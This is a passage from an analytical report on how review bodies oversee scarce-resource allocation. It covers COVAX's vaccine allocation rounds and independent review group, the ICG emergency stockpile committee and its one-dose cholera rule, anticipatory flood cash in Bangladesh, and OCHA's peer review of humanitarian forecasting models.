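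Even the simple version contains two value judgements. The rule gives a country with many elderly people the same percentage as a country with few, although COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. Also, *c* included only vaccine that came through COVAX, so a country that had bought doses for half its population directly from a manufacturer was treated as if it had none.

### The February 2021 round

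On 15 February 2021, WHO authorised two versions of the AstraZeneca vaccine for emergency use, one made in a South Korean factory and the other by the Serum Institute of India. The taskforce completed its report on how to share them on 19 February. The taskforce proposed dividing 237,468,000 doses among 142 participants up to May. At two doses per person, that was enough for 5.52 per cent of the population in the average country. The taskforce had also set aside 5 per cent of the supply as a buffer.

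All 12 members of the review group attended its meetings on 22 and 23 February, and they reached consensus without recording any divergent view. The deputy director-general confirmed the result, and Gavi had published the figures for each country by 2 March. Gavi first announced this allocation as round 1 but later renumbered it round 2, as Itad does, because COVAX had already assigned 1.2 million Pfizer doses to 18 countries on 29 January.

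The group decided four days after the taskforce's report, including a weekend. It was faster in round 5, when, according to Gavi, the taskforce shared its proposal on 6 July and the group decided on 8 July.

India's government caused a much longer delay when it stopped the Serum Institute from exporting vaccine as infections surged in the country. Gavi's *Allocation Round 4* (2021) dates the interruption from March 2021, while Cooper and colleagues date the ban to April. COVAX had assigned about 161.5 million Serum Institute doses to 60 countries in the February round, and Itad notes that COVAX later cut this to 30 million. The institute's supplies resumed only in November. The interruption therefore lasted seven or eight months, compared with four days for the review, and abolishing the review would not have supplied any of the missing doses.

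The review may not even have delayed deliveries in February, because countries still had to complete import permits and liability agreements and wanted three months' notice of a delivery. But donated doses sometimes arrived with little shelf life left, and COVAX staff then had to allocate them within a few days. A four-day review could have used up most of that time. A standing vaccine stockpile is closer to this second situation, because it already holds its doses when an outbreak starts.

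### How allocations bypassed the group

COVAX ran the first phase of its allocations, up to early 2022, through 14 rounds and 13 "administrative adjustments". Itad counts 1.6 billion doses in total and attributes 45 per cent of them to adjustments, but the adjustments it lists add up to about 645 million doses, which is closer to 40 per cent. By either figure, a large share of the doses was allocated through adjustments, which did not normally include the full review.

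The table shows how much the group's part varied even among the larger decisions.

| Allocation | Approved | Doses | Check by the independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | January 2021 | 1.2 million | None |
| Round 2 | February 2021 | 237.5 million | Two meetings, consensus |
| Round 4 | June 2021 | 17.4 million | None |
| Adjustment 2 | September 2021 | 19.3 million | Reviewed because it exceeded 5 million doses |
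| Round 7 | September 2021 | 85.6 million | No formal review |
| Rounds 8 and 9 | October 2021 | 138 million | Formal review |
| Round 11 | November 2021 | 25.3 million | Non-objection |

Round 1 took place before the group had begun its work. In round 4, COVAX skipped both the algorithm and the review. Many countries had given people a first dose of the Serum Institute's vaccine but had none for the second, so the taskforce manually matched the quantities countries had received between February and April. The COVAX Allocation Leadership Group approved the list on 8 June. COVAX had good reason to hurry, and copying an earlier delivery leaves little room for favouritism, but staff still made some choices. Devex, a news outlet on international development, reported that Rwanda and Mauritania had received first shipments but got nothing in this round. A Gavi spokesperson told Devex that the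 countries left out, or given different quantities, had recently received donated or redeployed doses. That explanation may be sound, but a reviewer would have checked it before the doses left.

In most adjustments, staff reassigned doses that countries had refused, or delivered what COVAX still owed to paying countries under a contract that was about to close. The two largest adjustments did neither, and together they made up about 70 per cent of all the doses in Itad's list of adjustments. One assigned 320 million Pfizer doses for March to September 2022, using a special team's estimates of how many adults remained unvaccinated and how much Pfizer vaccine each country could store and use. The other gave India 130 million doses.

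India received the doses because Gavi's board had decided in 2020 to reserve a fifth of the donor-funded supply for that country. By the time COVAX delivered them, India's vaccination coverage was too high for it to qualify for the regular round then under way. Itad concludes that this allocation worked against the principle of equitable allocation. The review group might not have been able to stop it, since Gavi's board had made the commitment, not the taskforce, but the group could at least have recorded an objection.

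Itad judges that seven other adjustments, taken on their own, were unlikely to serve the aim of fair distribution, mostly because the doses went to a small number of countries that could pay for them or use them quickly. It also measured how far each channel departed from population shares, with zero meaning that doses were exactly proportional to population. Donations scored 19 per cent, rounds 24 per cent and adjustments 42 per cent (Itad reports all three as negative numbers). The gap does not prove that the missing review made adjustments less fair, because leftover doses sent to two countries will always look uneven on this measure, and later rounds took some of the adjustments into account.

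### A threshold and a silent approval

COVAX required the independent group to review any reallocation of more than 5 million doses. The group validated adjustment 2 under this rule, after countries had refused part of their share from round 6. Itad mentions no such review for adjustment 1, although it reassigned 8.9 million doses.

A threshold like this reserves reviewers' time for the decisions that affect the most people, which is sensible when doses are about to expire. But the number of doses is a poor guide to the ethical stakes. Adjustments 5 and 6 came to about 1.2 million and 350,000 doses, well below the threshold, and each went to two countries that were paying for their own vaccine. Itad considers both unlikely to fit the aim of equity. Half a million doses would also have made a huge difference to a small island state but no visible difference in Nigeria. COVAX could have set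 a second threshold in doses per head, or had the group review every reallocation to a better-supplied country, whatever its size. Because the rule applied to each reallocation separately, staff could in principle have divided a large one into several small ones, although there is no sign that they did.

For round 11, the taskforce asked the group to validate the proposal by non-objection, meaning it would take effect unless a member objected in time. The Serum Institute was exporting again, and COVAX hoped to ship 25.3 million doses to 12 countries before the end of the year. The volumes were uncertain, and the institute might confirm them only at the last moment. Under the ordinary procedure, the group would have had to meet again each time the number changed.

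Non-objection keeps reviewers from holding up allocations, but the outcome doesn't show whether a member checked the figures and agreed or never opened the file. This risk was fairly small in round 11 because the taskforce had few choices to make. Many countries were outside the area covered by the institute's licence, had already received enough through COVAX or did not want the vaccine. The procedure would be harder to defend for a proposal like the one in February 2021, which had 142 participants and a new rule to apply.

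### What happened on 17 September 2021

Accounts of round 7, which assigned 85.6 million doses for October 2021, seem to conflict. Itad states that the round did not include a formal review. But WHO's list of the group's documents, *Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group (IAVG)*, has an entry for a decision on 17 September 2021, and COVAX approved the round that same month.

The decision most likely concerned adjustment 2, which Itad dates to the same month and says the group validated. The group's statement in WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access* (2021), published on 24 September, fits this reading. In it, members report that they met on 17 September. They welcome the "recent exceptional allocation round" and support its approach, but do not claim to have validated it.

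This is still an inference, and Itad's list contains at least one mistake. It describes the doses in adjustment 2 as Pfizer vaccine left over from round 6, but Gavi's *Allocation Round 6* (2021) shows that round 6 contained only two Chinese vaccines, Sinopharm and Sinovac. If Itad is right about the review, the group discussed the most important change in COVAX's allocation policy at a meeting whose formal business was a smaller batch of refused doses.

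### What the group changed

The group altered some proposals. Itad reports that the group asked for minor amendments, such as giving more priority to countries with many people at high risk. That request addressed a weakness of proportional shares, which don't account for how vulnerable a population is. Itad does not name the round or the number of doses involved, so the size of the change is unclear.

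The group accepted most proposals, and Gavi's notices for the February round and for rounds 5 and 6 all record consensus. This agreement could mean that the proposals were good. The taskforce was also applying a published framework, and the terms of reference allowed discussion before the group's formal decision, so some disagreements may have been resolved at that stage.

It could also mean that members were not equipped to object. Interviewees told the evaluators that the group was not always well enough informed to analyse the proposals rigorously and question them. They attributed this to the number of considerations and the short time members had, and did not accuse the taskforce of withholding anything. Cooper and colleagues found that most people outside the taskforce considered the algorithm too complex to understand. Some called the whole mechanism a "black box" whose results nobody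 could fully explain afterwards. Taskforce members accepted part of this criticism, but most thought the algorithm handled a difficult optimisation problem well.

Both views of the algorithm can be correct, because software can find a good solution without giving a reviewer any way to see why it is good. A member who receives 142 figures and cannot trace them to their inputs can check little more than whether they look plausible. Governments also could not learn how COVAX had arrived at their countries' shares, so the scheme fell short of the publicity condition for a fair process.

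The group's terms of reference could have eased this problem with little delay by requiring the taskforce to attach a simple calculation of each country's proportional share. Members could then have gone straight to the countries where the proposal differed from that share and asked why. In February 2021, a small state's allocation might have differed because of minimum batch sizes, which is an acceptable reason. A large unexplained difference would have justified a meeting.

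### From population shares to low coverage

By mid-2021 the larger problem was the rule itself. The algorithm was working as intended, but *c* did not include vaccine from other sources. In the clearest example, COVAX allocated Britain 270,000 doses in round 3, for delivery between April and June. About 20 per cent of Britain's people had already had a first dose by February, and 60 per cent had by June. In many low-income countries, first-dose coverage stayed below 10 per cent until the end of the year.

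Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and COVAX has 1 million courses to share between them. The first has vaccinated 60 per cent of its people with vaccine it bought itself, and the second has vaccinated nobody. If *c* counts only COVAX vaccine, it is zero for both countries, and each gets 500,000 courses. Changing only the definition of *c*, so that it counts all vaccine, gives the entire million to the second country.

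Gavi had reasons for leaving vaccine from other sources out of the formula. Paying countries had joined on the understanding that they would receive their share, and Gavi had legal obligations to them. COVAX had not required participants to report their private purchases, and the existing data were often poor. Some also worried about appearing to punish governments for finding vaccine elsewhere while COVAX itself was delivering so little. According to Cooper and colleagues, many of those involved doubted the argument about data, since WHO was publishing vaccination coverage for each country. The evaluators describe early and mid-2021 as a critical window, when political will and public demand for vaccination in poorer countries were at their highest. Proportional shares still favoured the poor to some extent, because most people live in lower-income countries.

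The policy changed in September. Round 7 reserved the October supply for countries where vaccine from all sources had reached less than 15 per cent of the population. Rounds 8 and 9 followed in October as a compromise. Half the doses in round 8 were for countries that had received enough vaccine through COVAX for less than 20 per cent of their people. Half the doses in round 9 were for countries that had received enough from all sources for less than 20 per cent. The independent group formally reviewed rounds 8 and 9.

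The initiative seems to have come from WHO and Gavi staff, not from the reviewers. Itad credits the taskforce with a series of measures to direct more vaccine to countries that relied on COVAX. Gavi's *Annex B* (2021), a paper for its September board meeting, proposed to take total coverage into account from the fourth quarter. Gavi estimated at the time that 57 countries depended on COVAX as their main or only source. Cooper and colleagues report tension between the lead officials of Gavi and WHO over whether to count vaccine from outside COVAX at all, and differing opinions within the taskforce. None of these accounts identifies the person or agency that first proposed round 7.

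The review group backed the new approach in its statement of 24 September and asked COVAX to continue it. Members said they were returning to issues they had raised before, so they may already have been pressing for something similar. But they had spent the spring and summer validating allocations under the old rule. Reviewers who examine one proposal at a time can confirm that each follows the rule even as the rule becomes less fair. COVAX needed someone with the authority to reopen the rule once circumstances had changed, and in practice WHO and Gavi had that authority.

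Some low-coverage countries could not use more doses quickly because they lacked cold storage, staff or public demand, and in round 7 COVAX had to raise its coverage limit to place all the vaccine. From round 10, COVAX gave more weight to a country's capacity to use doses. This prevents waste but also favours countries with stronger health systems. In adjustment 3, COVAX offered about 8 million doses close to expiry to five countries that could use them in time. Itad doubts that this was equitable, although the alternative may have been to throw the vaccine away.

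### How fair the result was

Cooper and colleagues judged the 2021 allocations to be broadly in line with equitable access, though several interviewees thought COVAX should have moved away from population shares earlier and more aggressively. Gavi, WHO, UNICEF and CEPI jointly commissioned a later evaluation, RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which is less favourable about the overall outcome. RTI credits COVAX with distributing nearly two billion doses, mainly to low-income countries, but concludes that it did not fully achieve its original goal of equitable access worldwide. Vaccination coverage stayed lower in low-income countries, which RTI attributes to late supply, difficulties getting vaccine to people within each country, and a fall in demand by the time doses were plentiful.

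The independent group could not have reversed any of these causes. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply before COVAX could. By late December 2021 the group had validated about 730 million doses, while the world had administered some 8 billion, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021). The doses it validated were therefore equal to about 9 per cent of the number administered. RTI also found that nobody can say with confidence how fairly governments distributed vaccine within their own borders, where COVAX's algorithm played no part.

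Supply exceeded demand for the first time in round 14, in January 2022, and COVAX began offering lower-income countries doses that they could accept or decline. From that spring, countries' requests determined most allocations. WHO then changed the group's role from validating proposals in advance to reviewing COVAX's allocations every quarter and advising on policy. The group might still be asked to approve particular allocations if vaccine became scarce again.

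## Emergency vaccine stockpiles: a committee with a 48-hour deadline

The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (ICG) decides on each government's request for cholera, meningitis, yellow fever or Ebola vaccine from emergency stockpiles. Its members apply written criteria, not a formula or a trained model, so there is no algorithm to review. The group is still a useful comparison for anyone designing a review body, because it decides individual cases in emergencies and its secretariat has timed each step.

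WHO, MSF, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) founded the group in 1997, after major meningitis outbreaks in Africa, and are still its members. They added yellow fever vaccine in 2001, cholera vaccine in 2013 and Ebola vaccine in 2021. *Reform of the International Coordinating Group for Vaccine Provision* (2019), an article in a WHO bulletin, counts 291 requests and more than 125 million doses released between 2006 and 2018. Gavi, which pays for the stockpiles, reports that 19 countries drew on them 63 times in 2025. Gavi's board also opened funding for an mpox stockpile that year and proposed that the group manage it, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2025).

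### What the members decide on

*Allocation of Oral Cholera Vaccines in Africa* (Maffioli and Lu, 2025) lists what a health ministry must send when it requests cholera vaccine. On the form, the ministry reports cases and deaths by week and place, any outbreaks in the past three years, and laboratory confirmation of 10 to 20 cases. It also estimates how many doses it needs, attaches a vaccination plan and a map, and answers questions about treatment, clean water and cold storage.

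The WHO-run secretariat sends the request to the four members. They consider the state of the outbreak, the proposed vaccination strategy, the doses left in the stockpile, any vaccine already in the country and practical readiness. They decide by consensus, so any one agency can block a decision. WHO lists these criteria without weights, so the members have to use their judgement if two countries qualify and there is enough vaccine for only one. They also take requests as they arrive, so approving one country's full request can leave too little for the next.

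The members often refuse or reduce requests. Figures presented by the secretariat's Mohammad Salim Reza (2022) in *ICG Perspective* imply that they approved 48 per cent of the cholera doses requested in 2019 and 71 per cent of those requested in the first nine months of 2022. The Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC), a partnership of more than 50 organisations, published the reasons for the 2019 decisions in *ICG OCV Requests 2019* (2019). The members refused four requests because the outbreak was clearly declining or over, and two because the risk of cholera was low. Two other countries received doses only for their highest-risk areas because vaccine was in short supply. *Global oral cholera vaccine use, 2013–2018* (Pezzoli, 2019) mentions an earlier refusal of a plan that covered only children.

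### Where the time goes

The 48-hour deadline comes from an older WHO Q&A, *International Coordinating Group (ICG) on Vaccine Provision*. WHO's current wording is two working days, so a decision on a request completed on Friday afternoon can come as late as Tuesday. In both versions, the period starts only once the country has supplied all the necessary information.

The table compares the targets with actual times for cholera vaccine.

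| Stage | Target | Median, 2013–2018 (Pezzoli) | Average, 2019 (GTFCC) | Average, 2016–2022 (Reza) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country submits a request | 7 days after confirming the outbreak | 26 days | 49 days | Not given |
| Secretariat circulates it | 1 day | Counted in the next row | 0.1 days | Not given |
| Members decide | 2 working days | 5 days, including queries | 1.6 days | 89% of decisions on target |
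| Vaccine arrives | 7 days | 13 days | 11.8 days | 16 days |
| Campaign starts | 10 days after arrival | 15 days | 27 days | 29 days |

Preparing the request is the slowest stage in both columns that include it. The 2019 averages add up to about 90 days. Preparing the request took more than half of that time, while circulation and the decision together took 2 per cent.

The sources report different decision times because they measure them differently. Pezzoli counts from the day the request arrived, includes the time countries took to answer questions, and reports a range of 0 to 180 days. The 1.6-day figure for 2019 probably excludes the time spent on those questions, as the target does. Maffioli and Lu, who studied 25 African countries from 2013 to 2019, report an average of 10.4 days, but a single request that took 180 days accounts for nearly a quarter of the total days. Their data also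 include preventive campaigns, for which a separate GTFCC working group approves the vaccine. This may help explain their average delivery time of 83 days, since vaccine for those campaigns often goes out in phases. They report an average of about 300 days between an outbreak and the first request, but could link few requests to an earlier outbreak.

The two-day target also understates the time and work the review requires, because ministries have to collect evidence and write a plan before the clock starts. *Rapid cholera outbreak control following catastrophic landslides and floods*, a Ugandan case study, describes the exchange of messages over a request as often time-consuming. Some of this work is necessary anyway, since a vaccination campaign needs a plan. Weak laboratories and governments' reluctance to report cholera add to the delay, and none of the figures separates these causes.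 Delay can also lead to a refusal, as it may have for some of the four countries whose outbreaks were already declining or over in 2019. The secretariat's plan for 2022 and 2023 included a simpler form, training and early calls with country teams.

Delivery is slow for other reasons. Vaccine reached the country within seven days for only 18 per cent of the cholera, meningitis and yellow fever requests that the group approved from 2016 to 2018. *Reform of the International Coordinating Group for Vaccine Provision* attributes much of the delay to national licensing and customs, and treats the missed target as outside the group's control. Reza also cites shortages of cargo flights and cold storage. This is a reasonable defence of the committee as a decision-making body, but UNICEF, one of its members, also organises the shipments.

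Published figures for 2025 give the number of outbreaks but not how many days the doses took to arrive. Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships*, a board paper, counts 64 outbreaks that needed international vaccine support by the end of October 2025, already more than in any previous full year. Gavi reported that countries' requests were all being met, which suggests that supply had improved.

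### From two cholera doses to one

On 19 October 2022 the group suspended the standard two-dose course in cholera outbreaks and switched to a single dose. It described the change as temporary and said it would allow more countries to receive vaccine (IFRC, 2022). Since January, 29 countries had reported cholera, compared with an average of fewer than 20 in the previous five years.

Manufacturers expected to produce 36 million doses of cholera vaccine in 2022. According to Health Policy Watch's *Global Spike of Cholera Cases Amidst Vaccine Shortage*, agencies had already shipped 24 million, and the group had approved another 8 million for second rounds in four countries. That left 4 million for every other need for the rest of the year. Cancelling the second rounds could have raised that reserve to 12 million.

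The group had been moving toward the new rule one request at a time. Eight days earlier, Reza had described how it approved two-round campaigns but shipped only the first-round doses. A country could get the rest if it reported on the first round and if stocks and other outbreaks allowed. The new rule applied the same restraint to every country, so members no longer had to argue over each second round separately.

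The medical evidence favoured one dose in the short term. Pezzoli cites a pooled estimate that one dose is 69 per cent effective within the first year (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 85 per cent). Two doses are about 76 per cent effective for at least three years. If the group has 2 million doses and everyone faces the same risk, giving one dose each to 2 million people prevents as many cases as fully protecting 1.38 million people, compared with 760,000 if 1 million people get two doses each.

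In general, if one dose has effectiveness *e*₁ and two doses have effectiveness *e*₂, the single dose prevents more cases during the outbreak whenever

2*e*₁ > *e*₂.

With *e*₂ at 76 per cent, *e*₁ has to exceed 38 per cent. The best estimate of *e*₁ is well above that, but the lower end of its confidence interval is slightly below.

Over a longer period, the two-dose plan can provide more protection. If two doses protect for three years and one dose for one year, the two-dose plan gives 2.28 million person-years of protection and the one-dose plan gives 1.38 million. Maffioli and Lu put the protection from one dose at only about six months, which would halve the one-dose figure. So the choice depends on how much more an infection prevented in this outbreak is worth than one prevented two years later. In October 2022, the case for prioritizing the current outbreak was strong because people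 in many countries were already falling ill. That case is weaker for a district where cholera returns every rainy season.

The new rule seems fair between two adults in the same outbreak. A first dose raises a person's protection from zero to about 69 per cent, while a second adds about 7 points in the short term. Giving the dose to the unvaccinated person therefore helps the worse-off of the two and prevents more cases, whereas in food aid, helping the worst-off often conflicts with achieving the most benefit overall.

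WHO acknowledged at the time that one dose appeared to protect children much less, as VaccineNation's *Cholera vaccine supply issues disrupt double dose regime* reported. Children under five are also at higher risk of cholera where the disease is endemic, so giving everyone one dose left those at higher risk with less protection. The group could have considered reserving second doses only for young children, although even two doses work less well at that age.

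The change helped countries whose outbreaks came later or whose requests were still waiting. The four countries with approved second rounds stood to lose most immediately, though they had no guarantee of those doses if their approvals were conditional. Countries without an outbreak also lost out, because the shortage stopped preventive campaigns in 2022. A government that knew cholera was likely to return had to wait for people to fall ill before it could get vaccine.

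The shortage continued for about two years. The stockpile was empty until early March 2024 and held 3.2 million doses that May, against a target of 5 million, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of cholera, External situation report #14* (2024). The stockpile could be empty while shipments continued. A Gavi spokesperson told Health Policy Watch that the group had approved 14 million doses in two months and that there could be short periods when all available doses were allocated.

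The one-dose rule was still in place in February 2026, although annual supply had risen from 35 million doses in 2022 to nearly 70 million in 2025, according to a joint release from Gavi, UNICEF and WHO (*Preventive Cholera Vaccination Resumes As Global Supply Reaches Critical Milestone*, allAfrica, 2026). The agencies restarted preventive vaccination with 3.6 million doses for Mozambique, 6.1 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 10.3 million for Bangladesh. They kept one dose as the standard in outbreaks and would consider two-dose campaigns case by case (*WHO announces restart of preventive cholera vaccinations after nearly 4-year halt*, The Independent). They could have used the extra vaccine to restore second doses in outbreaks first. Choosing prevention may well be right, but it is a new decision about priorities that the 2022 shortage no longer fully explains.

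### Members that apply, decide and deliver

Critics object that the agencies deciding on requests have other roles in the same operations. UNICEF buys and ships the vaccine, and all four members support campaigns in the field. A member agency can also submit a request on a ministry's behalf, according to WHO's *Oral Cholera vaccine stockpile*. In Maffioli and Lu's data, WHO made 21 per cent of the 85 African requests and MSF 12 per cent, so about a third came from agencies with a seat in the group. A few of these requests, however, went to the GTFCC instead.

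The arrangement falls short of an independent ethics review, because a member agency can judge a plan that its own staff helped write. However, these agencies know which roads are open and which clinics have working refrigerators, and an outside panel would have to ask them. The consensus rule also prevents an agency from approving its own request alone, though it is a weaker safeguard if members judge one another's requests leniently because they expect the same treatment. An auditor could check for this by comparing approval rates for members' requests with those for similar requests from ministries.

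The group has also faced doubts about how openly it decides. Its partners asked for an independent evaluation, which covered governance and the transparency of decisions from 2006 to 2017, according to WHO's *International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (2017)* (2025). The agencies later added an oversight body and an accountability framework that assigns responsibility for each part of delivery. UNICEF's *Global emergency vaccine stockpiles* gives the number of doses available. However, the published reasons for refusals are mostly totals by category, so people in a particular district cannot learn from them why their government's request failed. The one-dose decision was more open, since the group announced the rule and its reasons on the same day.

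Late requests have drawn the harshest criticism. *Preventing cholera outbreaks through early targeted interventions* contrasts two emergencies in 2017. In October, the stockpile's managers released 900,000 doses for Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh before anyone there had reported cholera. In Yemen, no vaccine arrived as suspected cases approached one million. The article blames WHO in particular for maintaining that vaccination was inappropriate once an outbreak had begun. The group eventually approved a request for Yemen, but Pezzoli records that the applicants cancelled it, a problem that a faster committee could not have solved.

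The countries least able to prepare a request may also be the ones that need vaccines most. Maffioli and Lu estimate that an outbreak raised the chance of a vaccine delivery one month later by about 80 percentage points in countries that were not in crisis, but by about 4 points in countries with many refugees and conflicts. The estimates are imprecise and rest on an index of cholera risk that includes political stability, which could affect deliveries directly. Still, a requirement to show cold storage and a workable plan is likely to count against a government at war. Maffioli and Lu propose agreeing on response plans before an outbreak, or using early surveillance data to trigger the process automatically.

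## Flood aid in Bangladesh: approving the model before the disaster

The UN has used automatic triggers for flood aid in Bangladesh since 2020, so that nobody has to write or judge a request while the water is rising. The approach, which aid workers call anticipatory action, combines a forecast, a trigger, a plan for what each agency will do, and money that a fund has committed in advance. Officials approve all of this before a flood, much as MSF's ethics board can approve a study protocol before anyone knows where the next outbreak will be.

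### From forecast to payment in July 2020

The 2020 pilot covered five districts along the Jamuna, the main course of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh. Its plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), set two triggers at the Bahadurabad gauging station. Agencies would start preparing when a ten-day forecast gave a better than even chance that the river would carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second, which happens about once in five years. They would hand out aid when the government's flood centre predicted, five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

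The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million. Most of it was for WFP, which planned to give 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of 61,500 households, including 6,000 that the Red Crescent would pay. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) would help 14,000 households protect their animals, seeds and tools. The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) would supply health and hygiene kits for about 15,000 women and girls. Bank transfers from CERF take too long, so the agencies arranged to spend their own cash first.

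*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates WFP's payments and gives the dates of most of the events below. The figure for the sum released on 4 July is from the United Nations (2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | The UN's Resident Coordinator in Bangladesh and the agencies endorse the plan |
| 26 June | The head of OCHA approves it |
| 4 July | The forecast reaches the readiness trigger, and CERF releases $5.2 million |
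| 11 July | The forecast reaches the activation trigger |
| 14 July | WFP sends cash to more than half of its recipients |
| 17 July | Predicted flood peak at Bahadurabad |
| 22 July | Most common date of the peak in the villages studied |
| 30 July | WFP makes its last payments |

WFP paid 23,434 households with CERF money, fewer than half of the 55,500 it had planned to pay. Payments funded by Germany and Korea brought the total to about 145,000 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. Even the payments of 30 July were early compared with 2019, when CERF's cash reached flooded households about 100 days after the peak.

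### What the early cash changed

WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash. Households on its lists that lacked a working bKash account received nothing, and Pople and colleagues used them as a comparison group. The phone survey, conducted ten to twelve weeks after the payments, covered 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 others. The last row of the table comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood.

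| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference for households selected for cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +5.7 percentage points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

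Most of the effects are modest, as expected from a payment worth two weeks of food in a flood that lasted over a month. The fall in hunger during the flood is much larger, but that estimate relies on people's memories. After five months, life satisfaction and children's meals no longer differed between the groups. Adults' diets did differ, although they had shown no clear difference in the first survey, a pattern that a single payment does not easily explain.

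The study was not randomised and had no data on income or wealth from before the flood. Recipients had slightly more schooling, and people who keep a mobile-money account working may also be better organised. The gains in food and life satisfaction held among respondents with no schooling, which makes it less likely that such differences explain them. Recipients may also have acted partly because they took news of the payment as a flood warning. Only 60 per cent of the comparison group reported any early warning, so better warnings alone might achieve some of the benefit.

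The study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show whether money sent before a flood does more good than the same money sent a few days after. Among recipients, each extra day of notice seemed to help children's food and life satisfaction slightly, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), also reported less costly borrowing, but the 2026 version found no clear effect on it.

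In July 2024 the Jamuna forecast reached CERF's trigger again. CERF paid $6.2 million to four agencies, as the Daily Sun reported in *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024). Khan (2024) puts the target at 400,000 people. According to ReliefWeb, the activation came four days before the flood and covered more people than any earlier anticipatory action for a fast-moving hazard. These figures show that the system could work at a larger scale, but they do not measure how much better off the recipients were.

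### Choosing the threshold

According to the pilot's plan, the five-day forecast had predicted 67 per cent of past floods, and 29 per cent of its alarms were false. Those figures are for another station, Sariakandi, and for the ordinary danger level instead of the higher level required to release the money, so the trigger's error rates could be higher or lower. Pople and colleagues call the forecasts highly accurate, but the chart they cite covers only the 2020 flood.

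Suppose an agency has records for 40 flood seasons, 8 of which brought a severe flood, and tests three possible triggers on them.

| Trigger | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low water level | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Middle water level | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| High water level | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Let *m* be the number of false alarms the agency would accept to avoid missing one flood. The best trigger is the one with the lowest value of

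*m* × (floods missed) + (false alarms).

This comes to *m* + 9 for the low trigger, 2*m* + 3 for the middle one and 4*m* + 1 for the high one. So the high trigger is best if *m* is below 1, the middle one if *m* is between 1 and 6, and the low one if *m* is above 6.

*m* depends only partly on facts, like the weight *w* in the earlier food example. Pople and colleagues point out that money paid in a year without a flood still goes to poor families, who spend most of it on food, so a false alarm does not waste the whole payment. But somebody still has to weigh the harm to a family that goes hungry in a missed flood against the good the same money could have done for people elsewhere.

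The Bangladesh trigger contains a similar judgement that looks purely technical. The government sets the danger level at the height of the fields, and houses usually stand about a metre higher. The planners chose to release money only at 0.85 metres above the danger level, when water would threaten people's homes. A lower flood could ruin a farmer's crop without triggering any aid.

CERF also guaranteed only one automatic payment in two years. A false alarm in June could use up the money that families needed in August, so false alarms can do more harm than the simple formula assumes. The readiness stage reduces this problem because agencies spend only a small amount on preparation and return the rest if no activation follows by the end of the season. This lets them prepare on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before they pay.

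Reviewers can set *m* during the months before the flood season, when they have time to study the records and ask both families and donors which errors they would accept. Once a forecast shows a flood coming, officials know which district is at risk and who may blame them for a mistake, so they would find it much harder to set a consistent threshold.

### OCHA's peer review of models

In *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data proposed a review for models of this kind. An organisation that has built a model, or wants to use one, submits it voluntarily. One of the Centre's staff moderates the review and chooses the experts from a pool. The experts are unpaid and cannot review a model from their own organisation. The draft framework provided for three reviewers, but the Centre's *Call for Reviewers* seeks only technical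 and ethical experts.

The technical reviewer checks the data, assumptions and accuracy tests, and reruns the code where possible. On the operational side, reviewers ask whether the forecast arrives in time, whether money and local staff are available to act on it, and whether a competing model gives a different result. The ethical questions include whether people consented to this use of their data, whether the output could identify vulnerable groups, and whether the model could repeat past mistakes. In *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, Poirier counts 17 potential ethical issues on the Centre's list, which is not meant to be complete.

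The ethical reviewer records the answers in an ethical matrix, a table adapted from the work of Cathy O'Neil, a writer on the harms of algorithms. Each row is a group with a stake in the model, and each column is a way the model could fail. The reviewer writes each group's concern in the corresponding cell, colours it by seriousness and recommends changes until the remaining risks are acceptable. Part of a matrix for a flood trigger might look like this:

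| | False alarm | Missed flood | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected families | Worrisome: they may ignore the next warning | Bad: no help before the water arrives | Bad: families missing from the lists get nothing |
| Donor | Bad: the money is gone and no flood came | Worrisome: the later response costs more | Worrisome: aid does not follow need |
| Government | Worrisome: people lose trust in its forecasts | Bad: more deaths and damage | Worrisome: districts complain of unfair treatment |

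The matrix shows disagreements about *m* but includes no rule for resolving them. Donors, for example, may worry most about a false alarm, and families about a missed flood.

If a model is not ready, the Centre can decline to review it and list what is missing. Otherwise, the organisation receives findings and recommendations. Under the 2019 draft, it then decides whether to revise the model and whether to publish the results. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), an account of workshops with the Centre, confirms that organisations do not have to follow the recommendations. Reviewers also rely on the organisation's own description of its model and may never learn whether it followed their advice.

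The ethical review of a typhoon trigger in the Philippines recommended that agencies plan for the model to fail and state how much of the decision to act depended on it. Netherlands Red Cross' *Typhoon impact model* (2022) reports that the model did not predict extreme damage from Typhoon Goni in 2020 until a few hours before landfall. In 2019, Typhoon Phanfone had met the trigger only 12 hours ahead, too late for any aid. The review took from September 2021 to July 2022, although the Centre had estimated one or two months in its draft. OCHA's plan for using the trigger covered 2021 and 2022, so the trigger was probably in use during much of the review.

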